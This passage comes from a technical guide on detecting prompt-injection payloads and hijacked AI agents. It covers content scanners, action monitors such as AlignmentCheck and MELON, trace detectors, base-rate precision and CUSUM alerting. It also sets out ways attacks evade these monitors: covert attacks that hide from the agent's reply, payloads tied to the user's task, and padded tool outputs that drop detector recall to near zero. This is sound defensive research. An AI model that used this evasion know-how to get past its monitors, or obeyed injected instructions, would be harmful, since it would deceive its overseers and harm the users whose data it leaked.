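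Defenders can make it harder for attackers to adapt by keeping the scanner's rules private and not returning its verdicts to the tool. They can't remove all feedback, because an attacker whose payload succeeds will usually find out. An attacker can also buy or download a common commercial scanner and test payloads on it privately.

### Scanning only a sample of responses

A defender might scan only some of a tool's responses to save time or money. Some scanners also skip text by default. CAITLYN, for example, lets a response through if the scan fails or takes too long, and reads only the beginning and end of very large inputs. The defender should log these cases so that nobody later mistakes unscanned text for clean text.

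Suppose that a scanner reads a randomly chosen share *s* of responses and has recall *r*. If the payload appears at random with exposure rate *p*, each call has a probability of *s* × *p* × *r* of producing a true alert, and the average wait for the first one is 1/(*spr*) calls. For the supplier-lookup tool, with an exposure rate of 2% and a scanner with 60% recall:

- Reading every response: 1 / (1 × 0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 83 calls
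- Reading one response in ten: 1 / (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.6) ≈ 833 calls

The tool returns a payload every 50 calls on average, so it will have returned about two payloads by the first alert in one case and 17 in the other. The table also shows results for a month of 10,000 calls, assuming the scanner blocks whatever it flags but nobody disables the tool.

| | Reads every response | Reads one in ten |
|---|---|---|
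| Average wait for the first true alert | 83 calls (6 hours) | 833 calls (2.5 days) |
| Payloads returned by then | 1.7 | 17 |
| Calls for a 95% chance of an alert | 249 | 2,495 |
| Payloads blocked in a month, out of 200 | 120 | 12 |
| Hijacks remaining in a month, out of 20 | 8 | 19 |

Sampling can therefore identify a bad source within days, especially if the defender pools alerts by source, but it does almost nothing to protect an individual call. If a clerk's agent receives a payload, there is a 6% chance that the scanner will check and block it. Sampling makes sense if the defender can disable the tool after an alert and scan all its saved responses. If a tool's output could lead to a payment or a deleted file, the scanner should check every response before the agent reads it.

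The sample should be random. If the scanner reads only the first response in each session, it will never catch a payload that appears only after the third call. The defender can also reduce the work without sampling by fingerprinting each supplier's note, so that the scanner can skip notes it has already passed. After updating the scanner, the defender should scan the old notes again.

These waiting times assume that the scanner has an independent 60% chance of catching the payload each time it reads it. That is reasonable if the payload's wording varies. If the tool always returns the same payload, the scanner will probably give the same verdict every time. A recall of 60% could then mean that it always catches six payloads in ten and never catches the other four, so a scanner that reads every response will either raise an alert after about 50 calls on average or never raise one. Reading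 more responses won't help with a payload that the scanner always misses, but a different kind of scanner or a monitor that reads only the agent's actions might catch it.

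## Detecting a hijack from the agent's actions

A monitor that watches the agent's actions can catch a payload that every content scanner missed. A language model affects the world only through its tool calls and the text it gives the user. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. In the purchasing clerk's case, the planted sentence might read like any other supplier's note, but the agent still has to call its email tool to request the catalogue, and the clerk never asked for an email.

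### What the actions don't reveal

A monitor that watches the agent's actions can't detect payloads that the agent ignores. The agent ignores 180 of the 200 payloads that the supplier-lookup tool returns each month.

Payloads that change only the agent's answer are also invisible in its actions. In one test case from *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), the attacker wanted the agent to praise a particular hotel. The agent checked and booked the hotel the user had asked about, made no extra tool calls, and added the praise to its reply.

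A harmful call can also look like the right one. If a supplier's note gives a false address for orders and the clerk has asked the agent to send an order, the agent calls the expected tool at the expected time but with the wrong address. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) separates errors in the choice of tool from errors in the arguments passed to it. This error is of the second kind, and a monitor can't detect it without a way to check the address.

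### Comparing each call with the user's request

The most direct method is to have another language model check each call against what the user asked for. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe a monitor of this kind called AlignmentCheck, which is part of an open-source security toolkit from Meta. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, often with some reasoning.
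2. AlignmentCheck gives a separate model the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and calls, and the proposed call with its arguments.
3. The model decides whether the call pursues a goal that the user didn't set.
4. If it does, the software stops the agent.

AlignmentCheck prompts a model to judge only the agent's latest call and to let doubtful calls pass. An unrelated call counts as misaligned only if it has some effect, so an agent that waits is not flagged. In one recorded case, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. AlignmentCheck passed the visit to the first person's site after 0.9 seconds. The agent then tried to open a site the user hadn't mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged that call after 1.5 seconds.

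Checking each call separately is useful because a hijacked session can still look successful as a whole. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipes, also switches on the microphone to record the room. The user may well get good recipes, but the recording has nothing to do with the request.

AlignmentCheck doesn't read tool outputs, so that a payload can't mislead it directly. The agent may still repeat the payload in its reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues also scan the monitor's input for known attack phrases. Without the tool outputs, however, the monitor can't check details that appear only there. If the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number is in the tool output, so the monitor can't tell whether the agent is using the number from the real invoice or one from a payload.

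With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught more than 83% of hijacking attempts and flagged 2.5% of harmless cases on Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 attacked scenarios. Meta also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from ten agent models. AlignmentCheck cut the attack success rate in these runs from 17.6% to 2.9%, or to 1.8% when combined with a text classifier. But the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, because AlignmentCheck flagged about a tenth of the successful harmless runs.

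The AgentDojo result may overstate how much harm the monitor would prevent. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged the run at any point, even after the harmful call. A recording also can't show what the agent would have done next if the software had blocked the call.

Smaller judge models raised far more false alarms, so a good check requires a large model at every step. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for agents that handle sensitive data or take critical actions. A defender who can't check every call can choose which calls to check based on their possible consequences. The catalogue payload works only through the email tool, so a monitor that checks every email and skips every search will still examine all 20 hijacks.

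The monitor also depends on tools having meaningful names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names, AlignmentCheck's score for separating attacked from harmless traces fell from 0.856 to 0.765, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is a weakness with third-party servers, because the server's operator chooses the names.

### Learning normal sequences of calls

Trace detectors look for unusual patterns in the agent's calls, and many don't need the user's request. The defender collects traces, converts each one into numbers, and trains a model to give high scores to traces that differ from normal ones or resemble known attacks. The detector flags any trace that scores above a threshold.

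The numbers can represent how often the agent called each tool, the order of the calls, their arguments, or general features such as session length and the share of calls that change something. Among the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues review, Praetor uses an automaton, a map of permitted steps from one state to the next, and also checks arguments. Skynet learns only from harmless traces. If most traces in the clerk's company contain a supplier search followed by a draft order, a search followed by an email to the supplier would get a high score.

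Abbasi and colleagues tested several simple detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic traces from areas such as email, banking and coding. A detector that used only ten general features scored 0.830. Adding the number of calls to each tool raised the score to 0.879, and a small neural network that also read the calls in order scored 0.936. The order of calls therefore seems to help detect hijacks, although these scores don't measure how many alerts would be real when attacks are rare.

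Some of that success came from the length of the tool outputs, which the attacker controls. In AgentDrift, attacked traces tended to have shorter tool outputs, probably because of how the data was generated, and the detectors had learned to rely on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the poisoned output in each attacked trace, recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that counted tools and from 68.2% to zero for the neural network. They didn't test whether agents would still obey the longer payloads. Even so, a detector meant to judge the agent's actions is safer without features from the tool's text.

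**Hijacks in the baseline.** A baseline of traces can contain hijacks, just as a baseline of tool outputs can contain payloads. Suppose the defender collects 500 sessions as examples of normal behaviour, and the supplier-lookup tool has been causing hijacks in 0.2% of sessions all along. The chance that the baseline contains at least one is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the detector permits every sequence in its baseline, a single hijacked session in the baseline could make it permit all later hijacks of the same kind. A larger baseline covers more rare legitimate work, but it's also more likely to contain a hijack.

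The defender could permit only sequences that appear in at least 1% of sessions. This would exclude the hijacks, but it would also raise an alarm whenever an employee did something legitimate but unusual. It's better to have a person review the rare sequences before the detector learns them. In a baseline of 500 sessions, those are the ones that appear in fewer than five sessions. The defender could also build the baseline in a test environment, using saved tool outputs that someone has already read. Both steps matter less if the payload first appears after the baseline period, as it would with a rug pull.

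### Running the step again without the user's task

Masked re-execution tests whether the agent would make the same call if the user had never asked for anything. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, developed a version that compares two runs at each step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call in the usual way.
2. The software joins all the stored tool outputs into one text and replaces the user's task with a neutral one, which is to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it.
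3. The same model responds to this masked input. The software saves any tool calls that the model proposes, but doesn't run them.
4. The software compares the agent's real call with every saved call from the masked runs. If any pair is similar enough, it stops the agent before the real call runs.

A call that appears in both the original run and the masked run probably came from the tool outputs, because the two runs share nothing else. If the clerk's agent proposes an email requesting a catalogue in both runs, the clerk probably did not ask for that email. A draft order for 500 bolts should appear only in the original run.

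To compare two calls, *c* and *h*, MELON converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, written φ(*c*) and φ(*h*). It then calculates

similarity = φ(*c*)·φ(*h*) / (|φ(*c*)| |φ(*h*)|)

and raises an alert if the result is above 0.8. For emails it compares only the recipients, so two messages to the attacker still match if their wording differs. When the researchers compared the model's written responses as well as its calls, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

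MELON keeps the masked run's tool calls from earlier steps because the two runs may reach the harmful action at different times. The masked run has no user task, so it can follow the payload immediately, while the original agent may finish some of the user's work first.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also cut the rate to about 1% on o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. A GPT-4o judge that read the tool outputs stopped nearly as many attacks, letting 1.27% succeed. But the judge ended the session whenever it detected a payload, so agents under attack completed only 20.8% of their users' tasks. Under MELON, which intervenes only when the agent is about to obey an injected instruction, they completed 58.8%.

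When there was no attack, MELON reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. It raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. In every false alarm, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from another source, such as a to-do list or a bill. Zhu, Yang and colleagues argue that these alerts identify real risks. That is reasonable for a web page anyone can edit, but an accounts department routinely follows the payment details on bills.

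The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the payload achieved its goal through the agent's answer, so there was no harmful call to compare. In another ten, the original run used results it already had while the masked run made the calls again, so the calls didn't match. The agent made up information it needed in four cases and called a nonexistent tool in the other four. An attacker could probably also evade MELON by tying the payload to the user's task. If the injected instruction is to send the user's order to a different address, the masked run has no order to send and may propose no call.

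When a payload is intermittent, the masked run must reuse the exact output that the agent received, as MELON does. If the software called the tool again and the payload appeared at random in 2% of responses, the second output would be clean 98% of the time. The masked run would then have no injected instruction to follow, and the software would wrongly attribute the harmful call to the user's request. It would catch at most 2% of hijacks. Ordinary tests could easily miss this mistake, because a test tool that always returns the payload will return it on the second call too.

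The masked run can also reveal payloads that the agent ignored. MELON takes no action when only the masked run proposes a call, since blocking an agent that resisted the payload would needlessly interrupt the user's work. But a defender could log these calls. For the supplier-lookup tool, the log might record calls from many of the 180 monthly exposures that leave no other trace in the agent's actions. It would also include calls prompted by harmless instructions in to-do lists and manuals, so someone would have to review it.

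A single masked run may not be enough for a model that behaves differently each time. Zhu, Yang and colleagues turned off random variation in their tests, and they propose averaging over *n* masked runs with different neutral tasks. If the average similarity is μ and the alert threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most

exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²).

With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5, and an average similarity of 0.3 for harmless calls and 0.7 for hijacks, this limit is about 0.03% for both kinds of error (the paper gives 0.018%). The formula assumes the runs' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same model and read the same payload. A hundred extra model calls at every step would also be far too expensive for most agents.

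### Hijacks that the final reply doesn't mention

Some organisations may hope that users will notice when an agent behaves strangely. Lee and colleagues tested whether the agent's final reply would reveal a successful attack. They ran 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo on four models, using five kinds of attack, with no defence and with each of five defences. When an attack succeeded, GPT-4o read the final reply and judged whether it revealed the attacker's task. The researchers call a successful attack covert if the reply gives no sign of it.

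In 2,087 successful attacks of existing kinds, the agent's reply tended to describe whatever the agent had done last. In 70.9% of the attacks that the reply revealed, the agent had gone straight from the attacker's task to its reply. In 67.7% of the attacks that the reply did not reveal, the agent had returned to the user's task first. The researchers then designed an attack that encourages the agent to return to the user's task. The table shows this attack's results without a defence and with Task Shield, an action monitor from 2024 that checks each proposed tool call against the user's task.

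| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Covert share of these | Succeeded despite Task Shield | Covert share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 65% | 11.2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 73% | 5.2% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 47% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 80% | 20.2% | 89% |

On every model, Task Shield stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but those that got past it were more likely to be covert. For some models, the share of covert attacks with Task Shield is only a rough estimate, since just 38 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. One possible explanation is that an action similar to the user's task is both harder for the monitor to recognise as an attack and less likely to stand out in the reply. If so, users are a poor backup for an action monitor because they tend to miss the same attacks.

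The share of successful attacks that are covert depends heavily on the attack. An older attack that imitates the format of a conversation succeeded in 32.1% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 2.6% of cases were both successful and covert. The GPT-4o judge appears reliable. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 as covert, while human reviewers labelled 201 as covert.

If these shares applied to the supplier-lookup tool, between 9 and 16 of its 20 monthly hijacks would leave no sign in the reply. Users might miss some of the others too, as the study measured what the replies contained and didn't test whether people read them carefully.

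Users might still notice that the agent has done its job badly. Under the new attack, the agent on Qwen3-235B completed 35.1% of its users' tasks, compared with 89.7% without an attack. A complaint about poor work is therefore a reason to check the trace, even if the user doesn't suspect an attack.

Lee and colleagues tested only single requests, with agents that hide their intermediate steps from the user. A user who can see every tool call has a better chance of noticing an unwanted email. The software can list the calls directly from the trace, so the list doesn't depend on what the model includes in its summary.

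### Stopping a call or finding it afterwards

A monitor can prevent harm only if it reaches a decision before the tool call runs. AlignmentCheck and MELON can both do this. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested read each trace after the session has finished, so their recall is the share of hijacks they find, and they prevent none. The hijacked agents that Zhu, Dong and colleagues tested nearly always acted in the step after reading the payload, so a blocking monitor may have to judge the first call after an exposure before it runs.

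Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the supplier-lookup tool's hijacks. If it blocks the calls, it will prevent 16 of the 20 in a month, even if nobody investigates the tool. If it reads only finished traces, the average wait for the first true alert is

1 / (0.002 × 0.8) = 625 sessions,

or about two days. By then, an average of 1.25 hijacks will have happened. Finding a hijack late can still prevent most of the later ones if someone recognises the alert as real and disables the tool. But if the first hijack sends the company's price list to a competitor, disabling the tool won't get it back.

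A detector that checks finished traces can take longer, use the agent's later actions as evidence, and compare sessions from many users. A blocking monitor has to decide within seconds, usually from one session, and its false alarms delay users instead of only taking up an analyst's time. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* describes a less disruptive response, in which the software holds the suspicious call and asks the user to confirm it. This works best if the user sees the actual recipient or file name, because the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's reasons.

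The defender can delay the actions that are hardest to undo. Holding outgoing emails and payments for ten minutes would allow time for a slower check, while searches and drafts could run immediately. If a hijacked agent reads a private file and then tries to email it, the slower check can stop the email even if the monitor missed the file read. A delay won't help with a payload that changes only the agent's answer, because there is no call to hold. In that case, the defender has to check the answer against the company's records before the user acts on it.

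## False alarms when attacks are rare

When a detector flags a finished trace, an analyst has to read it. This is worth the analyst's time only if enough of the alerts are real attacks. That share is the detector's precision. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so the same detector can have a precision of 94% in a laboratory test, where attacks are common, and 3% in use.

### Calculating precision

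Let π be the prevalence, the share of sessions that contain a hijack. Let *r* be the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Among *N* sessions, *N*π contain a hijack, and the detector flags *N*π*r* of them. The other *N*(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags *N*(1 − π)*f* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.025), or 94%, if half the sessions in a test contain hijacks. At the supplier-lookup tool's hijack rate of 0.2%, its precision is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0499), or 3%.

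At least half the alerts are real only if the false-positive rate *f* is at most π*r* / (1 − π), where π is the prevalence of attacks and *r* is the detector's recall. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that limit is 0.16% for a detector with 80% recall and 0.2% for one that catches every hijack. Raising recall therefore does little for precision, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% at 80% recall raises precision from 3% to 24%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, also concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in conventional computer security.

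Content scanners have this problem too. Shire and Kim (2026) trained three in *PIDS-Bench*, and the strongest had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an injection, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular scanner, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default setting and flagged about 3% of harmless text. If a scanner with these rates checked the supplier-lookup tool's responses, 2% of which carry a payload, only 13% of its alerts would be real.

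A narrow enough rule can be useful even when attacks are extremely rare. When Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for stock phrases, reviewers confirmed injections on 48% of the 20,350 flagged pages. The search wrongly flagged about nine pages in a million, but its recall is unknown.

### Hijack detectors at a 2% attack rate

Most published tests of hijack detectors do not show this effect. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. One of the audited detectors, MCPShield, comes from Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) and is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' defence of the same name.

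Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the alert threshold varies. The scores given earlier for the activation probes are AUROCs, which range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show what share of alerts would be real.

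Abbasi and colleagues measured each detector's recall and false-positive rate on 831 attacked and 825 harmless traces from AgentDrift, then used the formula to calculate what its precision would be if 2% of sessions contained a hijack. They set the trained detectors' thresholds to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, which compares each action with the user's request, used its own yes-or-no rule.

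| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |
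| Classifier that reads all the text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |

Only 20 of each 1,000 sessions would contain a hijack. The second detector would raise twelve false alerts for every true one, even though many papers would present its AUROC as a good result. The text classifier's seemingly perfect performance comes from quirks in the test data.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. About a quarter of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, which resemble attacks. The detector with tool counts flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary ones. Its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

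The sequence model has the best precision apart from the text classifier. Suppose it did equally well on the supplier-lookup tool's 10,000 monthly sessions, of which 0.2% contain a hijack:

- 20 × 0.682 ≈ 14 true alerts
- 9,980 × 0.045 ≈ 449 false alerts

About one alert in 34 would be real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would spend 77 hours a month reading traces, or nearly six hours for each hijack found. Abbasi and colleagues measured the two rates; the other figures are calculated for a hypothetical tool.

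Six hours may be worth spending to catch an agent that sends price lists to a competitor, but not to catch one that requests a catalogue. Some of the false alerts would also be useful, because they would come from sessions in which the agent read a payload and ignored it, and an analyst who opened the trace might find the payload. The detector with tool counts flagged 21.8% of failed attacks in AgentDrift.

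### New tools and unfamiliar data

That estimate assumes that the detector's training data included the agent's tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names. When all the tools were known, the sequence model was the best of the three simple detectors, and the ten-feature detector, which uses only general features and ignores tool names, was the worst. The order reversed once every name was hidden. The sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the tool-count detector's from 0.879 to 0.787, while the ten-feature detector's stayed at 0.830. The rankings switched when roughly half the tool calls went to unfamiliar tools.

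The sequence model's false-positive rate rose even more, from 4.5% to 73.7%, which would mean about 7,400 false alerts a month for the supplier-lookup tool. The model represents every unfamiliar tool by the same placeholder, which never appeared in its training data. The placeholder's values were therefore untrained, and they pushed harmless traces towards being classified as attacks.

Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, however many names the researchers hid. It also raised the AUROC with no known tools to 0.794. However, hiding every name is an extreme test, and a similar experiment on recorded AgentDojo runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors.

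The detectors did worse when tested on a different benchmark. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. The AgentDojo hijacks could be detected, since the same detector designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

A classifier can score nearly perfectly on AgentDrift or AgentDojo by learning patterns that come from how the benchmark was built. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless traces but only 5% of attacked ones, and it was the text classifier's strongest signal that a trace was harmless. In AgentDojo, five stock attack phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no harmless ones.

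AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. With Llama, it flagged 17.3% of harmless traces, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged 3.8%, which would raise precision to 32.0%, though the 95% interval is wide, from 20% to 59%. The same Claude model also flagged 31.3% of harmless traces in AgentDrift. A defender can't choose between the two models without testing them on local traces.

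The AgentDojo test also included only 392 harmless traces, and GPT-4o alone produced 81.3% of the hijacked ones. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the score may be inflated. A version of Llama 3.3 70B generated all of AgentDrift's synthetic traces, which may have helped AlignmentCheck when it ran on the same model.

### Questions to ask about a detector

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for people who evaluate detectors. Someone choosing a detector can turn them into questions:

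1. **What would its precision be if only 1% or 2% of sessions contained attacks?** The answer should come with a threshold and a margin of error.
2. **What kinds of harmless session did the test include?** Ask for a false-positive rate for each kind, and for the recall on each kind of attack.
3. **How many of the tools were new to it?** A test that uses only familiar tools gives little idea of how the detector will handle a new server.
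4. **Which data did the developers use to set the threshold?** If they used the test data, the results will be too good.
5. **How well does a simple word-based classifier do on the same test?** If it does nearly as well, the benchmark may reward recognising its wording. Ask also what happens when an attacker changes something they control, such as the length of a tool output.
6. **Does it work on a second benchmark?** If it doesn't, find out whether a detector trained on that benchmark would, and how the testers counted attacks that the agent ignored.
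7. **If it needs no training, how good are its built-in decisions?** AlignmentCheck ranks traces well, but most of its alerts could still be false.

Of the eleven evaluations in the audit, only the one for Praetor tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. Abbasi and colleagues' own attackers do not adapt.

### Setting the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. A practical way to choose the threshold is to start from the number of alerts that people have time to read. If analysts can read 100 alerts a month and the agents run 10,000 sessions in that time, the false-positive rate can be at most about 1%. The defender can run the detector on saved local sessions that someone has checked for attacks, and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. The defender can then plant attacks to estimate recall at that threshold.

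Showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alert, by the rule of three. The text classifier raised no false alerts on 825 traces, so its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could then be as low as 77%.

Thresholds also transfer badly to unfamiliar kinds of work. When Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to a new kind of work, they tried to correct the thresholds by using 200 unlabelled traces to restore the original number of alerts. The sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%. A defender who adjusts the threshold this way gets a manageable workload but may miss most hijacks without knowing it.

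Some false alarms remain at any sensible threshold. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts about security, such as requests for help writing instructions that resist attacks. One version of their strongest scanner scored 32% of these above 0.9, which indicates near certainty of an injection. No threshold cut false alarms on the prompts from public collections below 10% while keeping the scanner accurate on ordinary text, and the best average rate was 22.6%.

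After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples to the scanner's training data, its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similarly written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Format matters too, since the original scanner flagged 71.9% of harmless security prompts when they were wrapped in JSON, which many tools use for their outputs. The test used single prompts in English rather than real tool outputs, so the rates may be different in practice.

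A second check on each alert can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that makes a quick decision about each proposed action, then reasons carefully about those it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. That figure comes from only 52 actions, in which the agent had exceeded its instructions without any injection. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with five checked calls has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, if the monitor's errors are independent.

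The same approach might reduce the 463 monthly alerts from the sequence model. If AlignmentCheck with Claude reviewed them, it would keep about 12 true alerts and 17 false ones at its AgentDojo rates, or 12 true and 141 false at its AgentDrift rates. Both calculations assume that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because a strange but legitimate session could cause a false alert in both.

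The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. When Anthropic's system blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way. The system involves a person only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Asking people to approve each action is a poor alternative, since Anthropic found that users accept 93% of such requests and warns that many stop paying close attention.

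### Pooling alerts by source

Suppose a company's agents call each of 20 tools 10,000 times a month, and one of the tools returns a payload in 2% of its responses. A content scanner with 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 120 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so only about 6% of its alerts would be real attacks. A defender can learn more from these alerts by counting them for each tool.

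The poisoned tool would stand out clearly if the same alerts were grouped by tool, even though nearly half of its own alerts would be false. Each clean tool would have about 100 alerts, usually between 80 and 120, while the poisoned tool would have about 218.

The defender doesn't need to wait a month. Let *a*₀ be the share of responses that the scanner flags from a clean tool and *a*₁ the share from a poisoned one:

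- *a*₀ = 0.01
- *a*₁ = 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains how to find the sample size for testing such a rate with a normal approximation. Applied to these two rates, the method gives

*n* = [(1.645√(*a*₀(1 − *a*₀)) + 0.842√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁))) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀)]² ≈ 590 calls

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of flagging a clean tool to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of flagging the poisoned one. The supplier-lookup tool reaches 590 calls in less than two days, and by then it has returned about 12 payloads and caused one hijack. The approximation is rough for such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 680 calls, with the tool flagged at 12 or more alerts.

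Pooling the sequence model's hijack alerts would be far slower than pooling the scanner's. The model would flag 4.50% of sessions with a clean tool and 4.63% with the poisoned one, so by the same formula, detection would take about 165,000 sessions. That is more than 16 months of traffic, during which the tool would cause about 330 hijacks. The scanner is faster partly because it raises fewer false alarms and partly because payloads are ten times as common as hijacks in this hypothetical case. The gap could be wider with some real payloads, since Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed injections from the web at most 8% of the time when summarising pages. Hijack alerts are still worth investigating individually, because each real one is a case of harm.

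These sample sizes are hypothetical and depend on two assumptions. The first is that calls are independent. As NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* explains, the statistics behind such a test apply to a random sample. But if one harmless supplier note always triggers the scanner, a week of searches for that supplier could make a clean tool look poisoned. Grouping identical texts by fingerprint and having someone read each flagged text once solves this. If the payload's wording never changes and the scanner recognises it, the test needs only about 240 calls.

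The second assumption is that the defender knows the alert rate of a clean tool. If that rate is 1.5% rather than the assumed 1%, the exact test will flag a clean tool about a third of the time. If the defender measures the rate on the tool's own past responses, someone should first read the flagged ones. The sequence model would need a rate accurate to well within 0.13 percentage points, and an ordinary change in how staff use their agents could shift the rate by more than that.

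Testing more tools creates more false alarms. With 20 clean tools and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the test will wrongly flag one tool on average. Cutting the rate to 0.25% per tool keeps the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 near 5%, but raises the required sample from about 590 calls to 1,160.

### Running tests

The test of 590 calls is valid only if the defender checks the result once, at the end. A defender who checks after every response and stops at the first suspicious count will flag clean tools much more often than 5% of the time. Running tests allow for continuous checking, and one of the best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum). According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major practical use with yes-or-no outcomes was in medicine, to detect whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above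 an acceptable level.

CUSUM keeps a running total *C* for each tool. Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the scanner flags response *t* and 0 if it doesn't. In the version set out in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), the total starts at zero and changes after each response:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

*k* = ln((1 − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₁)) / ln(*a*₁(1 − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(1 − *a*₁)))

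For the supplier-lookup tool, *k* is about 0.015. Each alert adds 0.985 to the total and each unflagged response subtracts 0.015, so about 65 unflagged responses cancel one alert. A clean tool averages one alert per 100 responses, and its total keeps returning to zero. With the payload, the tool averages one alert per 46 responses, and its total climbs until it passes a limit and triggers an alarm.

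A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect an attack. The table gives approximate figures under the same two assumptions.

| Limit | Average calls before a clean tool raises a false alarm | Average calls to detect a payload in 2% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 9,600 (one month) | 540 (less than two days) |
| 7.5 | 110,000 (eleven months) | 1,000 (three days) |

The higher limit is better for a company with 20 tools, which would otherwise get about 20 false alarms a month. The defender can also choose a limit by simulation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) simulates a hospital with one operation a day to find the limit that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm within a year.

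CUSUM is particularly good at detecting bursts. If the payload appears in every response for fourteen hours, the scanner will flag 60% of those responses, and the total will pass 4.5 after about eight calls, or 35 minutes. Keeping a separate total for each client account would detect a payload aimed at one customer after about eight of that customer's calls.

Very rare payloads remain hard to detect. If the exposure rate is 0.2%, the scanner flags 1.12% of responses instead of 1%. This increase is too small to make the total climb, and even a single large test would need about 46,000 calls to detect the payloads.

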